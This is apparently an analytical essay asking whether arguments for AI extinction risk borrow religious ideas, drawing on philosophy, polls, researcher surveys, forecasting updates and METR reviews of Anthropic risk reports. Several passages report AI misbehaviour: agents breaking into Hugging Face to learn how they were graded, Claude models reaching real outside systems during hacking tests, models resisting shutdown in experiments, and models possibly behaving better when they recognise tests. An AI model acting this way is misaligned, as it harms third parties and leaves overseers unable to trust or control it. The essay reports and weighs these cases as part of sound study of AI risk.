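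The first premise is partly true, though it fits Ray Kurzweil's hopes much better than Eliezer Yudkowsky's fears. People can also accept the premise and reject the conclusion. In a debate described in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), the anthropologist Beth Singler compared the Singularity with the Rapture, in which God lifts the chosen to heaven. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, answered that AI's dangers are real whatever language people use for them. This does not contradict Singler, who said the issue was how people describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous.

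The second premise is a causal claim, and there is little evidence for it. Cegłowski counts four ways superintelligence could supposedly make people immortal: medicine that keeps the body young, scanning the brain into a computer, recreating the dead from other people's memories, and restoring us from a backup if we already live in a simulation. Someone afraid of dying might well want to believe in these, but the first three depend on a friendly superintelligence, and none of the four is a reason to expect extinction. A researcher could test the premise properly by comparing people who know the same amount about AI but differ in how strongly apocalyptic stories attract them.

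The objection depends most on the third premise. People can like an argument for a bad reason even when its premises are sound, so a critic has to name the premise that has no other support.

### Löwith, Blumenberg and inherited ideas

Philosophers had a similar dispute about the idea of progress. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith claimed that the modern belief in progress is a secular form of Christian eschatology. This is a secularisation thesis, a claim that a modern idea is a religious idea with God removed. In his account, the ancient Greeks saw history as a cycle, while Jews and Christians gave it a direction and a goal, which modern thinkers kept. Löwith's clearest example is Karl Marx, whose industrial workers resemble a chosen people and whose revolution resembles a last judgement, followed by a kingdom of freedom on Earth.

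Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that in eschatology something breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect a process already at work to continue. He proposed that the idea of progress had other origins, for example in astronomers' discovery that they could correct their predecessors by comparing observations across centuries. He also argued that anyone who accuses modern thinkers of taking an idea from religion has to identify the idea, show that it belonged to religion first, and show that the moderns took it.

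Blumenberg thought modern ideas so often look religious because Christianity had taught people to expect an answer to the question of what history as a whole is for. When they stopped believing the Christian answer, they kept asking the question, and philosophers stretched the idea of progress to answer it. They turned the modest observation that astronomy improves into a law that all of history must improve. Blumenberg called this use of a new idea to answer an inherited question "reoccupation". In his account, the mistake comes from stretching the new idea too far.

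Löwith's account suits Kurzweil, who expects history to lead inevitably to eternal life, but Blumenberg's suits the risk argument better. How history ends is an old question, but no religious doctrine says that a system trained towards one goal may end up pursuing another. Legends such as that of the golem come close. The argument also starts from the fact that companies are already building more capable systems.

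Blumenberg's work also suggests that critics can look for places where someone has stretched a limited finding to answer the question of how history ends, which is more useful than tracing an idea's religious ancestry. For example, an experiment might show that a model sometimes resists shutdown in an invented scenario. "Everyone on Earth will die" is a much broader claim, and each step from the experiment to that claim needs its own support.

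### The elimination test

One way to check the risk argument for hidden religious beliefs is to restate it without religious vocabulary. Any premise that depended on the idea of a god should then fail or weaken.

| Religious wording | Plain wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be a god | AI will outdo people at planning, research, persuasion and hacking | AI is better than people, but not all-powerful |
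| Its arrival is our destiny | Companies are trying to build it and may succeed | A certainty becomes a forecast |
| It will judge us | It will pursue a goal for which people don't matter | The machine needs no moral purpose |
| The day of reckoning will come | People may lose the ability to correct AI systems | The loss can be sudden or slow |

All five premises of the risk argument survive this translation. Yudkowsky's research organisation had already put its case in similar terms. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) ends with five propositions and says that giving up any one of them would create much more sympathy for Cegłowski's view:

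- A system can grow more powerful without growing kinder.
- Other things being equal, more computing ability brings more power.
- A system can use that ability to improve itself, in a loop whose doubling time is closer to weeks than to years.
- Companies have strong economic reasons to build systems that act on their own and pursue an assigned goal as far as they can.
- Human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of our brains, so it would be easier to build a problem-solver without them.

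A reader can dispute all of these premises without bringing up religion. MIRI defends the third, which is the boldest, by pointing out that computers already help engineers design better computers, and that an AI could change its own code in a way that people cannot change their brains. These are reasons to expect a loop of self-improvement, but they don't show that it would take weeks rather than years. A critic could fairly call this premise weak, but would need further evidence to call it religious, such as signs that people believe it because they want a sudden transformation.

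However, the test can miss faith that isn't expressed in religious words. Someone might believe on faith that "progress will continue", for example. After translating a premise, one also has to ask what reasons people give for it.

### Assumptions in the academic papers

The most systematic search for such hidden assumptions is a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases for papers on existential risk from AI and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and papers mainly about something else, they kept 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

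The reviewers found that many papers defined dangerous AI by properties such as consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling, and assumed that machines would acquire them. Papers usually took for granted that AI's abilities would grow, and rarely discussed the chips, money and politics that growth depends on. Some described a sudden loss of control. In parts of the literature, the reviewers saw "an almost messianic confidence" that machines would come to equal or surpass people.

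This is good evidence that such assumptions are common in academic journals. But Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" without giving numbers, so readers can't tell how common they are. They also left out books and online essays, where many of the best-known versions of the risk argument first appeared. And the flaws of a weak paper that assumes machine consciousness don't count against a stronger paper that makes no such assumption.

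The assumption of consciousness is the easiest to remove, because none of the five premises mentions it. MIRI also treats the mystery of consciousness as separate from the question of how a system solves problems.

Extreme intelligence is harder to remove from the argument, because the fifth premise says that a superintelligent system would defeat people's efforts to regain control. Cegłowski doubts that intelligence brings that much power. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to massacre emus in the 1930s but failed because the emus scattered. MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier, and that people are easier to persuade than cats. It adds that repeated conflicts favour the more intelligent side. For example, people once fought rats with clubs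 and now use traps, poison and birth control.

Yet people have tried for centuries to get rid of rats and there are still plenty of them, so being much cleverer than an opponent is not always enough to win completely. On the other hand, people seldom try as hard as they could to exterminate rats, and rats cannot stop people from doing most of what they want. The fifth premise therefore needs estimates of how large an advantage an AI would have and how large an advantage it would need, including against people helped by other AI systems. A word like "godlike" hides this question by implying an unlimited advantage. The premise may still be true if the advantage is limited.

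The risk argument depends less on inevitability than critics often suppose, since even Yudkowsky thinks people can decide not to build superintelligence. It does require that AI's abilities keep growing unless people intervene. In one of the 81 papers, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes this because he expects progress to run into physical limits on computer chips and falling returns to research. These are objections to the third premise in the plain-language version of the argument, and evidence about the speed of progress can support or weaken them.

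Bareis and colleagues call the belief that technology develops by its own logic "technological determinism". People can hold that belief for many non-religious reasons, such as having watched companies race each other. So even a paper that clearly assumes inevitability did not necessarily take that assumption from religion.

The reviewers also object that putting probabilities on future catastrophes makes authors seem precise and expert. They may be right, but false precision is a different fault from messianic confidence.

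### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

The last suspected assumption is that a single moment will decide everything, like the Last Judgement. Several papers in the review describe an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself so quickly that people have no time to respond. If the whole case for AI risk depended on such a moment, showing that it won't happen would refute the case.

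*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes two scenarios in which harm builds up over time. Both appeared in 2025, after Bareis and colleagues had finished their search. In the scenario by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems become better than people at more and more kinds of work. Employers need fewer workers, AI produces more of the culture, and governments rely on AI to run the state. Institutions that no longer need people slowly stop serving them, until people can't reverse the change. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario begins with separate harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. They weaken society until a chain of events makes it collapse.

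Neither scenario requires a machine to rebel or to take over in a single day. Both still end in a permanent loss, so they remain existential risks. But they lack the suddenness that makes other versions sound like prophecy, and disproving the intelligence explosion would not refute them.

Jedlička objects that both scenarios treat society as passive. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas in real societies people fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He concedes that the early revolts often had only brief effects, so resistance doesn't guarantee a good outcome. But anyone who predicts a gradual loss of control has to explain why resistance would fail.

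Jedlička himself proposes that expecting powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". He models this on a bank run, in which even a sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. His forecast explains a sudden break through ordinary sociology, so such a break is not a reliable sign of hidden religion.

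### The outside view

Cegłowski also argues that AI warnings look bad from the outside, even to readers who find the case for AI risk convincing. He compares them to a warning from people in robes who come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of discussion, you can't find a flaw in their case. If you take the inside view and judge the case by its details, you should believe them. But the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison. On the outside view, which uses the record of similar claims, they are probably a cult, however good their arguments sound.

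This is reasonable advice for someone who can't judge the arguments. If you know that clever people can convince you of almost anything, your being convinced is weak evidence that they are right. Cegłowski recalls being so easily persuaded by late-night radio that he would pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

MIRI concedes that an odd-sounding idea deserves some initial suspicion, but objects that the outside view counts against every unusual claim, including the true ones. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and only their arguments and results distinguish them. A useful objection has to succeed more often against false claims than against true ones. Mockery fails that test, because a clown who says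 that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Pointing out a warning's religious form fails it too, because true warnings of a near, global disaster have that form as well as false ones.

A second difficulty is choosing which track record to consult, because AI warnings belong to several groups of claims with very different records.

| Reference class | Record |
|---|---|
| Predictions that the world will soon end | All wrong so far |
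| Predictions that machines will soon match people | Wrong for decades. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within 20 years |
| Specialists' warnings about dangers from their own technology | Mixed |
| Encounters between a species and a more capable one | Often fatal for the less capable |

No rule of logic determines the right comparison group. A sensible choice would be the group whose members share whatever made the claims true or false. Prophets who calculated the date of the world's end from the Bible were wrong because the number of years in a biblical passage has no connection with floods or earthquakes. To put AI researchers in the same group, a critic has to show that the researchers' reasons are equally unconnected with what AI will do, which requires returning to the inside view and examining those reasons.

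Some people use the outside view to rank climate change above AI as a risk. They point out that climate models have produced accurate forecasts and that climate scientists expect known processes to continue, whereas people who warn about AI, like evangelical prophets, predict a break with history. The climate models' record is a good reason to trust them more. The likeness to prophecy adds little, since models with the same record would deserve the same trust even if the people who built them sounded like prophets.

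A ranking of risks must also depend on how bad the outcomes are. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 for misaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Reversing that order would mean dividing his AI estimate by more than 100. Distrust of speculative forecasts might justify that, but a resemblance to evangelical prophecy alone could hardly do so. Climate change may still deserve priority because of the harm it is already doing.

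### Why no one remembers a true extinction prophecy

Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong. Survivors would find the same record however dangerous their past had been, because a correct prediction would have left nobody alive.

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence the record of failed extinction warnings provides. Suppose people have issued 50 separate warnings. If each had a 5% chance of being right, humanity had about an 8% chance of surviving them all (0.95⁵⁰). If each had a 0.1% chance, humanity had about a 95% chance. Some philosophers hold that our survival therefore favours 0.1% over 5% by about 12 to 1. Others hold that it favours neither, because we could not have observed anything else.

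The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad supports the first view. A prisoner who finds that 50 marksmen have all missed could not have observed being hit, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, a long history of survival can be evidence that most of the warnings were never likely to come true. That history is much weaker evidence about a danger that did not exist during it, such as superintelligent AI.

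The selection effect also doesn't apply to predictions of disasters that would leave many people alive to record them, such as a flood in North America or a worldwide famine. When such a prediction fails, the failure counts fully against whoever made it and the method they used.

### Two fears about the atomic bomb

Cegłowski opens his talk with a doomsday fear that physicists took seriously. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere by making nitrogen atoms fuse in a chain reaction. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

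People feared that atomic weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, and also that they would destroy cities and perhaps civilisation. Both fears had an apocalyptic form, with fire from the sky, an end that could come soon, and a small group of experts who knew about it before everyone else. The atmosphere did not burn, but the bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within weeks of the first test. It took physics and observation to tell which fear was justified, because both had the same form.

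Nuclear war also continued to attract religious interpretations. In 1970 the American evangelist Hal Lindsey published a bestseller that linked it to biblical prophecy. Readers who feared nuclear war because of Lindsey had a poor reason, but thousands of warheads did exist. Fear of a real danger can fit an apocalyptic pattern, so the smuggling argument fails if it relies on the pattern alone.

The comparison is imperfect because the danger from nuclear weapons is better established than the danger from AI. Cegłowski notes that the physicists could trust their calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has equations that predict what a superintelligence would want, and no AI disaster has confirmed the danger as Hiroshima did. In 2016 he compared AI risk to string theory, a physics theory that is notoriously hard to test, because it was "completely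 inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Researchers can now test some of the argument's premises by checking whether models deceive people or resist being switched off, but they can't test a superintelligence because none exists.

### What happens when a date fails

A danger may still be real after the date predicted for it has passed. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. The decade passed without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident. Snow had been far too confident, but the weapons were still dangerous. How people respond when a prediction fails can therefore reveal more than the failure itself.

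The best-known account of such a failure is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, said that aliens had told her a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists joined the group, posing as believers. They reported that when neither flood nor saucers came, the believers became more convinced and started to recruit others. The book helped establish the theory of cognitive dissonance, about the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they do.

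That account now looks unreliable. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) used newly opened archives to show that the group had recruited eagerly before the date. Afterwards Martin recanted and the group broke up. The psychologists had also interfered. The believers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, left the house, and then returned to announce that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the famous message only after this. It said the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off.

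Other researchers mostly failed to find the same effect. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not increase recruitment and sometimes reduced it. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025), a separate survey of the research, concludes that groups most commonly collapse after a failed prophecy. Scholars had thought otherwise partly because surviving groups are easier to find and study. A critic therefore can't treat it as established psychology that people who fear AI would only grow more certain if their predicted dates passed.

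Most people who warn about AI don't give a specific date. *The Problem*, a 2025 summary of MIRI's position, says its authors would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A forecast this wide takes a long time to fail. Yudkowsky did give a year, 2010, in a nanotechnology forecast that failed, and this counts against his record.

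The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, makes more precise forecasts, but they concern how soon AI will take over AI development, not when people will die. The first of its two main milestones is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second is a "superhuman AI researcher", AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

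| Date in 2026 | Result or revision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February | Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, later corrected to about 75% | Comparison with the scenario's numerical predictions |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Models were completing longer software tasks sooner than expected |
| August | Forecasts became slightly earlier | New methods, based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on companies' revenue |
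| November | All the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | An estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past |

The February figures come from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred, and its authors published the evidence. In January, newspapers had reported that Kokotajlo was moving his forecast to a later date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the reports contained substantial errors, such as comparing the single most likely date in an old forecast with the median of a new one. These can differ by years when a forecast includes a small chance of very late dates, though some readers may take the explanation for an excuse.

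By April the evidence favored an earlier date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the change mainly to measurements from METR, a research group that tests how long a software task AI can complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that forecasting from those measurements had "huge weaknesses" and added other methods. The November revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical pace, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

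Unlike Martin, these forecasters move their dates in both directions, name the measurements that changed their minds, and publish scores that show they were wrong. But they choose their own methods and grade their own work, so outsiders should check the methods and the grades.

If longing for an imminent end were driving AI forecasts, they should usually err by predicting events too soon. *AI 2027* made that error about 2025, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) describes the opposite error. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for the best model had already risen from five hours to about 12, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Two examples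 can't establish which way AI forecasters usually err, but these don't suggest a consistent bias towards early dates.

The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be a clearer test, because the year has not yet begun. It applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If 2027 ends without such a system, the forecasters could say that the world heeded the warning, much as Martin said that her followers' light had cancelled the flood. Nobody could measure that light, but outsiders can check whether companies trained fewer large models or governments restricted them. If neither happened, the forecast will have failed.

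## The rival explanation that people are responding to evidence

Perhaps people became more worried about AI because they had more reason to worry. On this view, concern about extinction grew because AI systems became much more capable, the companies that built them did not fully control them, and people who knew this said so in public.

If AI had stopped improving in 2023, someone who was responding to evidence should have become less afraid of it, but someone who feared it because of *The Terminator* would probably have stayed afraid. Researchers can't test this directly because AI kept improving, but they can check some other predictions of the hypothesis that people are responding to evidence.

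- Concern should rise after surprising advances or failures of control, and fall after reassuring news. Old films and stable temperaments give no reason to expect this.
- People who know more about AI should respond more strongly to the evidence. If the evidence is alarming, they should worry more than people who know little.
- Informed people should worry about some systems more than others. They might think that today's AI is safe and a more capable successor won't be, a distinction that general anxiety wouldn't produce.

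### Milestones and polls

The table lists YouGov's figures for concern about AI ending the human race alongside some of the main advances in AI. Except for the mathematics result, the advances from 2025 and 2026 come from a review of the year that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote with a colleague in September 2026. They are campaigners, so they had reason to choose alarming events.

| Poll | Concerned | What AI had recently done |
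|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March |
| Late 2024 | 36% | OpenAI had released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, in September |
| June 2025 | 43% | AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, were starting to do hours of programming work |
| April 2026 | 45% | AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a national intelligence agency |

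Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, although the best models at the end of that period were clearly better than GPT-4 had been at the start. Concern therefore doesn't simply follow AI's abilities, though the rise in 2025 fits that explanation much better. The hacking result probably had little effect on the April 2026 figure, because Anthropic announced its response to the problem only that month, and the poll ended on 2 April.

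A more careful version of the hypothesis is that people respond to surprises. Suppose that in April 2023 a man thought there was a 30% chance that AI was about to become dangerous. He put the chance of an obvious disaster by the end of 2024 at 50% if it was and 5% if it wasn't. When 2024 ended without a disaster, updating by Bayes' rule would have lowered his 30% estimate to 18%. His concern would have fallen in response to evidence, even while the models improved.

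But this version can explain almost any shift in opinion after the fact. To test it, pollsters would have to record what people expected before each advance. The Quinnipiac University Poll came close in March 2026, when 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected and only 8% said it was developing more slowly. If respondents had given the opposite answer to the same question in 2024, the dip would be easier to attribute to evidence.

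The summer of 2026 should have been a better test, because AI systems escaped their developers' restrictions in ways anyone could understand. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that such incidents intensified concern about safety while warnings of extinction were reaching more of the public.

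OpenAI disclosed the break-in at the end of July, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, so most people heard about the incidents and the warnings within a few weeks of each other. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, attributes the surge of alarm mostly to the resignation. Polls taken in mid-September can't separate the effect of the break-in from that of the resignation. They also can't show whether people were responding to the evidence or to the news coverage, since most people learned about the break-in from the news.

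### Whether people who know more worry more

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never did. In late 2024, the share concerned was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% nationally, according to MarketingProfs. If the fear came mainly from films, one might expect familiarity with real AI to reduce it.

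Age explains part of the 2023 gap. Younger people tend to use AI more, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that year, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40% of frequent users were under 30 and 10% were 65 or over, and that the reverse was true of people who never used AI. Suppose also that 46% of people aged 30 to 64 were concerned, and that AI use made no difference to concern within each age group. Then 50% of frequent users and 41% of non-users would have been concerned, so age would account for 9 points of the 26-point gap.

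Interest in the subject could explain some of the rest. Frequent users were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause in AI development, but they were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. Perhaps they had more opinions. They were about as concerned as non-users about nuclear weapons ending the human race (70% and 69%), so they weren't more fearful about everything. Some people may also have started reading about AI or trying it because it already worried them.

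Quinnipiac University has newer figures from a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, but they are less direct because the poll measured concern about AI in general, not about extinction.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very excited | Not excited at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 12% | 36% |
| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 7% | 24% |
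| Just some | 35% | 83% | 4% | 28% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 3% | 54% |

Strong concern rises steadily with knowledge, and this time age isn't the reason. Generation Z were almost four times as likely as baby boomers to say they knew a great deal (22% against 6%), but slightly less likely to be very concerned (35% against 39%). However, the people who claimed the most knowledge were also the most likely to be very excited, and were no more likely to be concerned overall than the two middle groups. Knowledge seems to go with both stronger concern and stronger excitement.

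All these surveys rely on self-reported knowledge, so someone who has watched twenty alarming videos might honestly claim to know a great deal. The Clearer Thinking study also found no noticeable link between self-rated knowledge and concern about AI's problems in general.

Even real experience with AI gives people evidence on only part of the risk argument. A programmer who watches an agent finish a day's work in an hour learns how capable AI has become, but very little about whether a superintelligent system would resist correction. The link between use and concern is therefore consistent with people responding to evidence about AI's abilities, but we can infer much less from it about whether they have good evidence of misaligned goals.

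### What AI researchers think

People who build and study AI should know more than frequent users do. Well before ChatGPT, they were already expecting very capable AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

The most cited figures on extinction come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. In one version of the question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares report. A few very high answers can raise the mean this far above the median. If nine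 researchers say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers received an invitation, so roughly 14% took part. Half of those who answered the question put the chance at 5% or more. If the same held for all participants, the ones giving that estimate would make up only about 7% of the people invited. The true share among everyone invited could be close to half if those who didn't take part hold similar views, or far lower if worried researchers were more likely to reply.

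Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He objected that many of them took the doomers' view that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey used four different questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This shows that small changes of wording didn't matter much, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because all four questions named a catastrophe and asked how likely it was.

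Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers an open question about what worried them about AI. It contrasts the usual answers to such a question (misinformation, job losses and surveillance) with the 5% median. The headline overstates the contrast. A researcher who thinks first of misinformation may still put the chance of extinction at 5%, in the same way that many Americans are concerned about extinction but don't name AI among its most likely causes.

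Field's smaller survey, published in early 2025, shows how easily a single figure can mislead. Of the AI experts who took part, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is coherent for someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

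Field's respondents also rated some common reasons for scepticism. Forty-two percent thought AI that was better at science than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% thought people could always turn off a system that behaved badly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are hard to reconcile with the second opinion, because they pursued better grades by means nobody had authorised. Researchers' views may well have changed since, but in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 survey as its benchmark for expert opinion.

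Some sceptics accept the recent evidence but interpret it differently. Kapoor and Narayanan regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects spread over decades as people learn to use and control it. They look for a middle ground between treating the summer's incidents as security failures and as an alignment crisis. The philosopher Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are far more capable than reliable, and that this gap protects people from a takeover for now. He expects the gap to close as people reorganise their work around AI, and he worries more about that reorganisation than about a rebellion. Franzen also worries more about what people will do to each other with AI than about what AI will do by itself.

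The public mostly hears from a less typical group, and journalists have little reason to seek out a researcher who puts the risk at 3%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the published p(doom) estimates of 11 well-known people, from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Ten of the 11 estimates are 10% or higher, at least twice the median in the 2023 survey.

### What outside reviewers found

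The strongest evidence that AI companies have imperfect control of their systems comes from tests and incidents, not surveys. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that one outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

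The mistake explains how Claude reached real computers, but it is less clear what the incidents reveal about Claude's goals. According to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the mistake, not misaligned goals, best explained the incidents, but later walked that statement back. Together with OpenAI's incident, the Claude incidents support the risk argument's first premise, that systems may pursue a goal in ways their makers did not intend. Neither company lost control permanently, so the incidents do not directly support the fifth premise, that people could not regain control.

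Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives a more general assessment. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also lists ways this could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better during them. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

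The research group METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

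The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, has a harmful goal, and gets past the safeguards. Using invented numbers, if the chances are 1%, 10% and 50%, each assuming the earlier conditions are met, the risk is 0.05%. If a later model is certainly capable and nothing else changes, the risk rises a hundredfold, to 5%. Better alignment or safeguards could keep the risk low, but a finding that today's models are safe because they are limited doesn't show that more capable models will be safe.

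METR had reached similar conclusions before. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, again citing limited capabilities. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. That evidence included a survey about use of the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests.

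Limited capability is becoming a weaker reason for calm. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities from the tests alone, but thought it probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

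This evidence fits the third consequence of the hypothesis, that informed people should distinguish between systems. Evan Hubinger had made the same distinction in November 2025, ten months before he endorsed Coxon's warning. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. Someone who was merely anxious about AI would have little reason to praise the models he works on.

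### Deference and contagion

Most people who fear AI have not read METR's reviews. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of those who said they knew hardly anything about AI were at least somewhat concerned about it. If they are responding to evidence, they must be getting it through people they trust.

Believing something on another person's word can be reasonable. If a doctor examines a woman's X-ray and tells her that her wrist is broken, she has good grounds to believe it, even if she can't read X-rays herself. The doctor would have told her something else if the bone had been whole, so her belief depends on the state of her wrist. If her sister then believes it because she does, the sister's belief has the same basis.

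When a belief spreads by contagion, it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose a rumour spreads through an office that the water is unsafe, and each person believes it because the others look worried. If nobody tested the water, they would have believed the rumour whether or not it was true. Believing it can feel the same as it would if someone had tested the water, since in both cases people accept a claim they can't check from others they trust.

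Two questions help show whether people who take their view of AI risk from others are responding to evidence. The first is whether the view began with someone who examined the evidence and would have announced the opposite result. The second is whether listeners accept their source's judgement when it is reassuring as well as when it is alarming. Someone who quotes METR when it criticises Anthropic's safety case, but ignores its judgement that the present risk is low, is using METR to support an opinion he got elsewhere.

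METR does well on the first two questions. It has studied the models and published both reassuring and alarming conclusions about the same company. Its weak point is how much outsiders can see. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

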